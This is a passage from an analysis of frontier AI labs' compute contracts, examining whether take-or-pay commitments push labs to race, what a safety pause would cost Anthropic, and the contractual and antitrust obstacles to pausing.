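The dates aren't directly comparable, because each forecast describes a different achievement. The panel also answered in April and May, before the rapid progress of the autumn. Still, the forecasts span the whole life of the contracts. If the AI Futures Project is right, a surge could arrive around the time Anthropic's payments rise to $117 billion a year. The panel's median date falls after Anthropic's last payment, in 2045.

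In the ten-unit example, a surge needs only about a 17 percent chance to justify the lab's full order. Even the 20 percent estimate from Erdil, one of the more skeptical forecasters, is just enough. This helps explain why people who disagree sharply about AI can agree that labs should order a lot of compute. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that a lab with no compute would lose $20 billion in a surge, and nobody knows the real figure. A lab that can't survive the loss in a stall should also order less, even if the full order looks attractive on average.

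### What happened to the fiber networks

In the late 1990s, telephone companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fiber for the internet. WorldCom executives said traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is more than twelvefold growth a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko estimated in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) that it was doubling about once a year.

Companies that had built for twelvefold growth could not pay their debts when usage only doubled each year. Usage kept rising throughout the crash, but competition between half-empty networks pushed prices down. Of the four futures, the crash most resembles the one in which capability rises and revenue lags.

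Global Crossing, which had built a network linking several continents, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. ST Telemedia, a Singaporean company, bought 61.5 percent of the reorganized business for $250 million. In 2011 a competitor, Level 3, agreed to buy the whole company for about $3 billion, including debt. The cables had stayed useful, but most of the people who paid for them never got their money back. Similarly, even if AI data centers eventually find a use, a lab, its landlord or its lenders may still lose money on them.

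AI chips would also hold up badly over such a wait. Fiber in the ground lasts for decades, and companies can multiply its capacity by putting better equipment at each end. Global Crossing went bankrupt nine years before Level 3 bought it. Chips and servers, which are most of the cost of an AI data center, last perhaps four to six years, so most of the investment would be gone after nine years. Only the land, the power connection and parts of the building last the way fiber does.

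In other ways the AI companies are in a stronger position than the fiber companies were. Much of the fiber sat unused from the start, whereas almost every AI chip was in use in 2026. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta also have large profits from other businesses, which Global Crossing lacked. OpenAI, Oracle and the neoclouds resemble the fiber companies more closely, because they depend more on outside money or on a few customers.

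The fiber crash also hurt companies that stayed solvent. Anyone who buys a network for a few cents on the dollar can charge less than a rival that paid full price and still make a profit. After an AI crash, new labs could rent chips cheaply from the buyers of bankrupt data centers. A lab that had survived with its contracts intact would have to compete with these new labs while still owing the old price for every chip.

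## Do commitments push firms to race and to release products sooner?

Commitments give AI companies several reasons to race, but competition alone could explain most of what they had done by December 2026. In textbook economics, money that a company has already spent, or must pay no matter what it decides, should not affect its choices. That is why the small cloud firm discussed earlier kept its data center running at a loss.

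Economists and psychologists have found five ways such costs can still change what a company does. They can make extra compute look cheap, keep rivals out, leave lenders with the losses, force the company to find cash by a certain date, or make managers unwilling to abandon a plan.

### Compute that a lab has already paid for

A lab that pays only for the compute it uses will turn down work that earns less than the compute costs. Under a take-or-pay contract, the same work can be worth doing, because the lab must pay for the compute whether or not it uses it.

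Suppose a lab is considering three uses of compute that each need $10 million of capacity. It could serve extra customers who would pay $6 million, train a small model that should bring in $8 million, or do safety research that it values at $3 million. The last column of the table is for a lab with no idle capacity, which would have to turn away customers who pay $20 million for the same compute.

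| Use of the compute | Lab pays only for what it uses | Take-or-pay, with idle capacity | Take-or-pay, no idle capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve extra customers | −$4 million | +$6 million | −$14 million |
| Train a small model | −$2 million | +$8 million | −$12 million |
| Do safety research | −$7 million | +$3 million | −$17 million |

Idle capacity gives the lab a reason to cut prices and train more models, but also to do more safety research, so it doesn't by itself favor speed over safety. A company that owns its chips is in nearly the same position, except that it still pays for power, which is a small part of the total cost.

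Labs had little idle capacity in 2026, though. Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, fungible pool", and demand has historically exceeded capacity, according to its prospectus, quoted in Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Anthropic therefore can't sell the compute it uses for training. Extra compute was also expensive, because Anthropic had to buy it on short-term contracts. This could reverse in a slump. If labs had all ordered too much compute, they would gain from selling it at almost any price that covered their other costs.

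Having the chips can also speed up the race, regardless of who paid for them, because a lab that received the same compute as a gift would train more models too. The commitment itself speeds up the race further only if owing the money changes how the lab uses the compute.

### Capacity that keeps rivals out

Michael Spence argued in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977) that an established company can discourage newcomers by holding spare capacity, because they expect the company to flood the market if they enter. Avinash Dixit argued in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980) that newcomers should believe this only if the company has paid for the capacity irreversibly, so that using it is still the most profitable choice after they enter.

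Suppose the price of a unit of AI service is $100 minus the total number of units sold. Each unit costs $30 in compute and $10 in other expenses. If two labs buy compute as they need it, each sells 20 units at $60 and makes a $400 profit.

Now suppose one lab has already paid for enough compute to sell 40 units. Each sale costs it only another $10, so it will sell all 40 even if a rival enters. The rival's best option is then to sell 10 units at $50, for a profit of $100 before the cost of entering. If entering costs $200, the rival stays out. The committed lab then has the market to itself and makes $800 after paying for the compute.

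A contract that the lab can cancel has no such effect, because the rival knows the lab would cut back. The strategy also doesn't work well against rivals who have already committed. If both labs in the example had paid for 40 units, they would sell more and earn less.

Evidence from other industries that companies build capacity to keep competitors out is weak. Marvin Lieberman studied 38 chemical products in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (1987) and found that established producers rarely built spare capacity for this purpose. In AI, SpaceX develops its own models and still rents capacity to Anthropic, which a company trying to keep compute from its rivals would not do.

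### When lenders bear part of the loss

Michael Jensen and William Meckling pointed out in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) that the owners of an indebted company can gain from a gamble that loses money on average. Suppose a lab owes $10 billion. If it tests its next model thoroughly, the company will be worth $12 billion, which leaves $2 billion for the owners. If it releases the model early, the company is equally likely to be worth $20 billion or nothing. Early release therefore lowers the company's average value to $10 billion but raises the owners' average share to $5 billion.

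The early release lowers the company's expected value to $10 billion. But it gives the owners an even chance of keeping $10 billion, for an expected value of $5 billion. The lenders' expected repayment falls from $10 billion to $5 billion.

James Brander and Tracy Lewis extended the argument to competition in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (1986). Owners of an indebted company lose nothing more once it is bankrupt, so they plan for the outcomes in which it survives. If it survives when demand is strong, they produce more than a company without debt would, and rivals respond by producing less.

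Lenders can protect themselves by charging more interest or restricting what the company does, and competitors don't always back down. Judith Chevalier's *Do LBO Supermarkets Charge More?* (1995) examines supermarket chains that had borrowed heavily for buyouts. Prices tended to rise where local rivals were also deep in debt and to fall where a rival had little debt, which suggests that debt can also make companies compete less.

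Debt can even stop a company from investing, as Stewart Myers showed in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977). Suppose the lab owes $10 billion but is worth only $8 billion. Its owners could put in $1 billion for a training run that would add $1.5 billion of value, but they will refuse because all of that value would go to the lenders. They would refuse to pay for safety work for the same reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that if AI spending fails to bring in revenue, companies across the industry may also sharply cut what they spend on larger models, which would slow progress.

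All these effects depend on a real chance of default. Anthropic, with almost $250 billion of cash after its November share sales, was far from default, while OpenAI was closer to it. Jensen and Meckling also assume that managers act for the owners. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance investors' financial interests with those of the people its conduct affects and with its public purpose. This legally allows its directors to turn down a gamble that would benefit shareholders, but doesn't require them to.

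### Payments with a date

Suppose a lab has $3 billion in cash and spends $500 million a month more than it takes in, so it will run out of money in six months. Its next model will bring in enough revenue to close the gap. The model could be ready in five months with basic testing or in eight with thorough testing. The lab has to release it early unless it can borrow $1 billion to cover the last two months.

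A lender who believed in the model would be willing to lend to the lab. Payment dates therefore matter most for labs that can't easily borrow or sell shares, and a fall in confidence in AI could put several labs in that position at once.

Airlines provide some evidence, since they too have high fixed costs and sell capacity that is worthless if unused. In *Firm Financial Condition and Airline Price Wars* (2002), Meghan Busse found that U.S. airlines in worse financial condition were more likely to start price wars.

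Anthropic has connected its commitments to its need for growth more directly than most companies have. In its prospectus, Kahn reports, Anthropic warns that it can pay for its compute only if it wins more customers and its revenue grows fast. This is good evidence that Anthropic needs revenue but weaker evidence that it will release products sooner. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the warning doesn't mention releases.

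The payment dates were not yet pressing in 2026 either. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion. The pressure should grow from October 2027, when Anthropic's payments rise sharply. OpenAI has less cash and could come under pressure sooner if its revenue stays flat.

### Managers who stick with their own choices

For *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive dividing $20 million of research money between two divisions. Half had already chosen which division should get an earlier $10 million, while the others learned that a previous executive had chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly. Students who had chosen the division themselves and learned that it had done badly gave it about $13 million. The other three groups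 gave it an average of $8 million to $9.5 million.

In an experiment in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an airline company that had spent 90 percent of a $10 million budget on a new plane when a competitor began selling a better one. About 85 percent said they would spend the last $1 million to finish it. When the company had not spent anything yet, only 17 percent said they would spend $1 million on such a plane.

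Arkes and Blumer also gave discounts to randomly chosen season-ticket buyers at a university theater. Buyers who paid full price went to about 4.1 plays in the first half of the season, compared with 3.3 for those with discounts. The difference disappeared in the second half, so the effect of having paid more may fade over time.

The basic effect has replicated, although it is small. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues asked more than 6,000 people in 36 groups whether they would go to a football game on a freezing day. People who imagined they had paid for the ticket were somewhat keener to go than those who imagined it had been free.

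There is less evidence from real managers. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput studied 132 California banks in *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997) and found that banks wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. New managers may have been more willing to admit their predecessors' mistakes, but a bank in trouble might also replace its managers and write off loans for other reasons.

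AI companies may be especially prone to this problem when the people who signed the contracts are hard to remove. Anthropic's co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, although a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board. However, OpenAI dropped Stargate sites and cut its spending plans within months of announcing them, which suggests that its managers can admit a mistake.

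*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), a conceptual paper, combines financial pressure with this reluctance. It argues that if productivity disappoints for long enough, companies may face "pressure to accelerate automation in order to validate prior investment expectations". Nobody has yet measured this in AI companies.

### What models of AI races assume about money

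*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early and influential model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins with a safe AI, 1 − *e* if a rival wins with a safe AI, and 0 if there is a disaster. The parameter *e* is the level of "enmity" between teams.

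Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the chance of a disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*).

With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, which gives an even chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance rises to 80 percent.

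The model has no compute bills, capital or debt, but debt is easy to add. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing to a rival is worth 0.5, and each of two teams owes *D*. A disaster bankrupts both teams, so their owners get nothing but no longer have to repay. Owners still gain 0.5 by winning instead of losing, because they repay the debt either way. But the winner's owners now lose only 1 − *D* in a disaster. When *µ* is 1, the safety level becomes 1 − *D* for debts of up to 0.5.

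| Debt of each team | Owners' value if they win | Owners' value if a rival wins | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |

The teams are less careful in this example because a disaster cancels the debt. If the owners had to repay it even after a disaster, every outcome would be worth *D* less and the teams would choose the same level of safety as before.

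The same thing happens in a more recent model from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms advance their technology until they stop for good, and keep earning from what they have built. If the firms can see each other stop, neither goes beyond the point where the yearly risk of disaster equals the yearly percentage gain in profit from continuing.

Their firms owe nothing, but fixed payments would raise that limit. If the payments take *c* out of a profit of *π*, they multiply the risk a firm will accept by

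*π* / (*π* − *c*).

If fixed payments take half of a firm's profit, an advance that raises profit by 10 percent a year raises what is left for the owners by 20 percent. The firm will then accept a yearly risk of 20 percent instead of 10 percent. This effect is strongest for a firm with thin profits and large commitments.

A second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms pause and resume development. Firms race when the risk of catastrophe is low and hold back without any agreement when it is high enough. Holding back becomes harder if firms can temporarily hide new capabilities from each other. The model assumes that development has no direct cost and that a firm has no bills to pay while it pauses.

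Other models deal with compute directly. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, labs buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Three numbers determine what a lower price does. Safety improves with the compute spent on it at a rate *α*, performance improves with its own compute at a rate *β*, and higher performance makes safety harder to achieve at a rate *θ*. For identical labs, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if

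*θ* > *α* / *β*.

If a lab multiplies both kinds of compute by *k*, its odds of avoiding causing a disaster are multiplied by *k*<sup>*α* − *θβ*</sup>. When *α* and *β* are both 0.5, doubling all its compute lowers those odds by 16% if *θ* is 1.5 but raises them by 19% if *θ* is 0.5.

The labs in this model pay the same price for every unit. A take-or-pay contract cuts the price of the next unit to zero until the lab reaches the contract's minimum. The contract's effect on safety should therefore also depend on *θ*, which nobody has measured for today's models. Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to a single lab makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can't keep up and it can be careful without losing the race.

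*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build AGI, an AI with broadly human-level abilities, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner on average, but whether it also raises the risk depends on the size of the market. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both speed and risk. So if one company's commitments did keep rivals out, they could make the race slower and safer.

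A third model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), suggests how strongly competition can push labs to race even without debt. Three labs choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research. Each lab's compute doubles every six months at no cost, and the model leaves out revenue from customers. In the main scenario, racing labs spend half their compute on research and finish a critical stage of AI development in 18 months. They would take 69 months if they followed a common rule that served their joint interest.

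Gan measures the pressure to race by how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard, a measure of disaster risk that adds up over time, for a lab to accept the delay. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 percent for each month of delay. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, each lab's disregard for the risk it puts on the other two labs for 0.5, and the contest to lead the market for about 7.5.

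Expensive financing would make the labs more impatient. Gan assumes a discount rate of 3 percent a year. If the labs had to pay 12 percent for financing, impatience and disregard for others would together contribute 3 instead of 0.75, and the total would rise to about 10.5. That is close to the 10.6 Gan finds for four racing labs, which spend 95 percent of their compute on research, the most the model allows. A lab that has to borrow at high rates to meet its commitments could therefore race noticeably harder, even when most of the pressure to race comes from competition.

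| Model | What firms choose | What it assumes about money |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Level of safety | No capital, compute costs or debt |
| Jensen and colleagues | Amount of compute, and its split between performance and safety | Firms pay for every unit, with no minimum |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Split of resources between speed and safety | Firms have scarce resources |
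| Fudenberg and Koh | When to stop, or how fast to advance | No fixed payments |
| Gan | Share of compute for capability research | Compute grows by itself, and revenue from customers is left out |

None of these models includes a bill that a lab must pay whether or not it keeps developing. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) deals more directly with investment, using real options theory to study the race between the United States and China. The standard theory predicts that both countries will delay under such uncertainty, but both are speeding up.

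### What the companies have done

If commitments speed up releases, labs should release more often after signing large contracts. OpenAI released two major models in the year to August 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and at least four in the following year (o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5). Its large contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon became public between September and November 2025, after most of this acceleration. But OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate in January 2025, so OpenAI may already have been planning for large bills.

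Anthropic fits the prediction better. It released three new versions of Opus, one of its largest models, in the 20 months to November 2025, and at least five in the next 12 months. But its compute and revenue grew very quickly in the same period, and AI was doing more of its research. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked three of those versions, Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Rushed releases could explain that, but so could ordinary mistakes.

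Prices have fallen at labs with and without large commitments. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80 percent in June 2025, before the big cloud contracts. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with no known commitments on this scale, cut its prices by more than half that September, after finding a cheaper way to run its model. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by two thirds in November, six days after Google released Gemini 3.

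Anthropic also gave up revenue through price cuts and discounts in the third quarter of 2026, even though it was paying extra for short-term compute. Competition is a more likely reason than idle chips, since a lab paying extra for compute isn't trying to fill spare capacity. Competitive pressure may also grow. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Morningstar that Nvidia can offer powerful open models cheaply because it mainly wants to sell chips, which could lower the prices Anthropic can charge.

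Anthropic's discounts for customers who promise a minimum spend over several years look more like a result of its commitments, because guaranteed income is worth more to a company with large fixed costs. But many companies without such costs also offer discounts for long contracts.

OpenAI's use of advertising is probably the best sign that it needed revenue. Altman called ads a "last resort" in May 2024, but OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in February 2026, within months of signing its largest contracts. But in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman had declared a "code red" and told staff to delay advertising and other projects so they could focus on improving ChatGPT, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. That delay suggests OpenAI was not desperate for cash. The company released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks after the code red.

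Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep ads out of Claude and later signed much larger infrastructure commitments. Most of its revenue comes from businesses, so it had less to gain from ads than OpenAI, which has far more users who pay nothing.

### Telling commitments apart from competition

Competition can cause both the commitments and the fast releases, so finding them together is weak evidence that commitments speed up releases. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes hyperscalers' spending as partly defensive, because a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and its partnerships with labs.

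Gan's results can't show whether commitments push labs to race. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research, then sets the strength of competition at whatever level produces that figure. If commitments were also pushing labs to race, this estimate of competition would include their effect.

Timing could help separate the two explanations. If a lab releases models or cuts prices mainly after its rivals do, as OpenAI did in December 2025, competition is the simpler explanation. If it does so shortly before a large payment is due, when no rival has launched anything, its commitments are probably responsible. Anthropic's payments rise in October 2027, which will offer a test, although the company could make the result harder to interpret by raising money first.

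Contract terms offer a better way to separate the effect of commitments from that of competition. A lab that owes a minimum payment for compute each year, and has used less than the payment covers, has a reason to use more before the year ends, while a lab whose minimum applies to the whole contract can wait. If price cuts or new training runs clustered at the end of contract years, competition wouldn't explain the timing, but the companies don't publish enough about their compute use for outsiders to check.

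Comparing labs that have similar rivals but different finances would also help. Alphabet has committed more than OpenAI or Anthropic, but it can pay from its other businesses. If Google DeepMind releases models as often as OpenAI and Anthropic do and matches their price cuts, a need for cash can't be the main reason for the pace. If OpenAI hurries more than Google whenever investors become nervous, its bills are probably part of the reason.

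## What would a safety slowdown cost a firm with large commitments?

A lab that stopped training models for safety reasons would lose the extra revenue that better models would have brought in and the business that went to rivals, less anything it earned by using the idle compute for something else. It would owe for the compute it had ordered whether or not it stopped, so that bill is not a cost of stopping. A six-month pause in early 2026 would probably have cost Anthropic several billion dollars, which it could have afforded. Its commitments make the sums much larger from 2027.

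### Five kinds of slowdown

| Slowdown | Revenue that stops | Obligations that continue |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Sales of the new model until it comes out | All |
| Pause in training, with existing models still on sale | None at first, then sales of the models the lab would have trained | All, including rent on idle training compute |
| Cap on training compute | Sales that only a larger model could win | All |
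| Limit on using AI for research | None at first, but better models arrive later | All, though some compute becomes free for customers |
| Halt to new data centers | Sales that need more capacity than already exists | Rent on finished sites and payments for chips on order |

A delayed release is the easiest kind of slowdown to reverse. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a month, a three-month delay costs the lab up to $3 billion, and less if customers keep paying for the old model.

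A cap on the compute used in each training run can leave a lab with plenty to do. If the limit were $500 million per run, a lab with $6.5 billion of research compute could still do 13 runs. A cap on total compute would work more like a partial pause.

A limit on using AI for research would free up the compute that runs research agents, and the lab could sell that capacity instead. The limit would most hurt a lab that had ordered compute because it expected AI to speed up its research.

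For the first four kinds, a firm loses less if its rivals slow down too, because its customers have nothing newer to switch to. With a halt to new data centers, a firm can lose more if its rivals also stop. A hyperscaler that stopped building alone could sell the chips it had on order to rivals with room for them, but if every company stopped, none would have room and all would still owe for their orders. AI labs would be better off than hyperscalers, since compute in finished data centers would become scarcer and labs with fixed-price contracts would keep paying the old price.

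### Six months without training at Anthropic

Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for Anthropic's research computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 is too high to be compute alone and probably includes other research costs, such as salaries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a lower figure, $8.945 billion, for all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure in those six months.

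Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute for serving customers, which leaves about $6.5 billion of compute for research, or 2.7 times as much. Downing (2026) similarly reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving customers took less than a third of the compute bill.

Suppose Anthropic had stopped all training and other research computing for those six months and kept selling its existing models. It could have done three things with the $6.5 billion of compute.

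It could have left the compute idle. The bill would have been the same, and so would revenue, as long as customers stayed.

Anthropic could have sold the idle compute as inference. It earned about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar it spent serving customers. At that rate, selling all the idle compute would have brought in another $44 billion, but Anthropic would have needed almost four times as much usage. Selling a tenth would have brought in $4.4 billion and required 27 percent more usage.

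Anthropic could also have moved the compute to safety research. That would have brought in no revenue, so its cash position would have been the same as with idle compute, but it would have had $6.5 billion worth of computing for safety work. Some of that work requires training models, so the terms of the pause would have had to allow that training.

The table shows how Anthropic's revenue over the six months would have changed. In the last two columns, customers move 5 or 10 percent of their remaining spending to rivals each month.

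| Use of the idle compute | Nobody leaves | 5% leaves each month | 10% leaves each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | 0 | −$2.6 billion | −$4.8 billion |
| Safety research | 0 | −$2.6 billion | −$4.8 billion |
| Inference, with buyers for 10% of it | +$4.4 billion | +$1.8 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| Inference, with buyers for 25% of it | +$11.1 billion | +$8.5 billion | +$6.3 billion |

The losses would continue after the pause. If customers moved 10 percent of their remaining spending elsewhere each month, Anthropic's monthly revenue would be 47 percent lower by the sixth month. If it won those customers back steadily over the next six months, it would lose roughly another $3.8 billion in revenue during that time.

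The table also leaves out growth that depended on better models. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. If a pause had kept revenue at the first-quarter level, Anthropic would have missed out on about $6.9 billion in second-quarter revenue. Some of that growth would have come anyway, as businesses found more uses for models they already had.

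Anthropic could have absorbed a loss of that size, because investors were eager to buy its shares. But its compute bill has since grown quickly. Sacra puts compute and infrastructure at $9.863 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half. Payments are due to rise to about $117 billion a year in October 2027. If research still took the same share then, a six-month pause would leave Anthropic with about $43 billion of compute to sell, reassign or leave idle.

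### Unmet demand and newer rivals

Selling idle compute works only if customers want more of the existing models. Anthropic's purchase of $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter is some evidence that customers wanted more, since Cape Fear Advisors notes that the company bought it when demand exceeded its long-term capacity. However, Anthropic uses the same pool of compute for research and for serving customers, so its own researchers may have caused much of the shortage.

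A paused lab could also use its training compute to replace expensive rented capacity. If Anthropic paused after March 2027 and immediately gave SpaceX 90 days' notice, it would save about $9 billion in the last three months of a six-month pause. It might not get that capacity back afterward.

It's hard to say how quickly customers would leave. Mowshowitz blames weaker models for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, but the company's revenue still rose. So a short period with weaker models doesn't necessarily drive customers away, at least while the whole market is growing.

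A paused lab would fall further behind every month. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a group that tests AI models, that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If rivals kept up that pace for six months, their models could handle tasks almost three times as long as the paused lab's.

Unmet demand for a paused lab's models would probably shrink as rivals improved, because people waiting for capacity could also choose rivals' newer models. The table's most favorable results, which combine many new buyers with few departures, are therefore more likely if the pause is short or every lab joins it.

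Falling revenue could also reduce Anthropic's access to financing. Zinner reports that Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more through 2030, an amount that falls by up to $10 billion if Google used an option to buy shares alongside the public offering. Google can defer some of the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets.

### If every lab pauses at once

When all labs pause, none of them loses customers to a newer model, but they all have spare compute to sell. If every lab divided its compute as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, moving all of it to inference would multiply the supply of inference compute by 3.7.

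The effect on revenue depends on how much usage grows when prices fall. If a 1 percent price cut raises usage by about *ε* percent, selling the whole supply multiplies the labs' combined revenue by

3.7^(1 − 1/*ε*).

With *ε* at 2, prices fall by about half and revenue nearly doubles. With *ε* at 1, revenue stays the same. With *ε* at 0.5, prices fall by 93 percent and the labs lose almost three quarters of their revenue.

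In the last case, labs would do better if they all left some compute idle. But under take-or-pay contracts, each lab gains from selling its spare compute at almost any price, even if the others lose more than it gains. An industry-wide pause could therefore start a price war over existing models.

### Chips that arrive during a pause

Contracted chips keep arriving while a lab pauses training. When the pause ends, the lab has more compute than when it stopped, so its models may improve suddenly. This stored-up capacity is often called an overhang. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals, calls such compute "dry tinder" that could cause very fast progress if an international agreement to slow down collapsed.

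Suppose a lab's compute doubles every year, and its progress depends only on the total compute it spends on research. If the lab pauses for a year, it resumes with twice the compute it had before.

| When the lab would have reached a milestone without the pause | Delay from a one-year pause |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 12 months |
| After 1 year | 7 months |
| After 2 years | 4 months |
| After 3 years | 2 months |

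In general, if compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a pause of *T* years delays a milestone that was *s* years away by

log(1 + (*g*^*T* − 1)/*g*^*s*) / log *g* years.

The pause still delays every milestone, and the lab never has more compute than it would have had without pausing. But after resuming, it does the first year's worth of research in seven months, which leaves less time to find problems in one model before starting the next. Long contracts make the jump in compute larger, because a lab that could cancel its orders during the pause would resume with fewer chips.

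One reply is to slow deliveries during the pause. If the lab in the example received every later shipment a year late, it would resume with its original compute, and the pause would delay all milestones by the full year. This could also save the lab money. Sean points out that Anthropic pays its cloud minimums only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. The suppliers would bear the cost of waiting unless they sold the chips to someone else. If they sold them to a lab outside the pause, that lab would speed up.

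Another reply is to cap the lab's research compute at its pre-pause level even after the pause ends. The first year's worth of research would then take about 17 months instead of seven. The lab could still sell the rest of its growing capacity as inference. If it did so under multi-year contracts, it could not quickly move that compute back to training even after the cap ended.

Limits on compute don't stop all progress. The AI Futures Project warns that during a pause, labs could stockpile training data and engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. For international agreements, the group has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", so that neither side could race ahead if the agreement failed. It considers this less important for a pause in one country, which would probably be shorter. If a lab's leased chips were destroyed, the lab would also still owe rent on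 them, with no services to sell.

### Can a lab suspend its contracts?

A force majeure clause excuses a company that can't perform a contract because of an event outside its control, such as a war, a flood or a government order. A change-of-law clause sets out what happens if a new law makes performing the contract illegal or more expensive. It may let the parties change the price or end the contract.

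A voluntary pause probably wouldn't trigger a force majeure or change-in-law clause. Force majeure requires an event outside the lab's control, and the lab chose to pause. A change-in-law clause requires a new law, which a company policy or industry pledge is not. Courts in New York, whose law governs many large commercial contracts, also read force majeure clauses narrowly. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), the state's highest court refused to excuse a roller-rink operator that could no longer get the insurance its lease required, because the clause did not cover the loss of insurance. Anthropic's exit rights with Google, Amazon and Microsoft wouldn't help either, since they depend on a failure by the supplier.

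Even a legal ban on training might not free a lab from paying rent on its compute. Many force majeure clauses don't excuse a party from paying, and the lab could still use the compute to serve customers. In 2021 a federal court in New York ruled that the clothing chain Gap still owed rent on a Manhattan store it had closed during the pandemic. A lab would have a stronger case if its contract allowed it to use the compute only for training.

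A ban on new data centers would help labs more. If a supplier could not legally finish a building, a force majeure clause might excuse it from delivering the capacity, and the lab would generally not have to pay for compute it never received.

### Would an agreed pause be legal?

An agreement with rivals to pause would protect a lab's revenue best, but it is also the kind of pause most likely to break American antitrust law. Anthropic wrote in an essay, quoted by Felstead in the legal publication Lawfare, that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is". It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so and could prove it.

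Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they treat some kinds as illegal *per se*, meaning they don't consider any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint promise to stop developing and releasing models could look like one.

The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed several versions of a scheme in which a lab pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs then pause work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal agreement among the labs, but one lab's failed test can still stop another lab's work. A formal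 agreement is the riskiest version, because the notices, checks and penalties that would make it effective would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement.

Safety may not be a good defense to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by tests, since the possible harm from AI is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside the transaction.

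Labs could also argue that a training pause frees compute for customers and so increases the supply of existing models. That would be a reasonable reply to a claim that they were raising current prices, but it wouldn't answer the objection that they had agreed to withhold better products.

Losing an antitrust case over an agreement to pause could cost the labs more than the pause itself. Successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so if customers proved that the agreement had cost them $2 billion, the labs could owe $6 billion. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

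A law requiring labs to stop when their models reached certain capabilities would largely remove the antitrust problem, because labs that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead thinks such a law is unlikely soon. In the meantime, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance on safety agreements. The two agencies have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked for protection for AI safety work.

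### A proposal to pace American labs

Government rules would avoid the antitrust problem and could bind all American labs at once. The AI Futures Project wrote its four options after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to pace development.

The simplest option is a temporary pause in which labs may use their compute only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle. In the Anthropic example, the company cannot move the compute to safety research, so the cost depends on how much extra inference it can sell.

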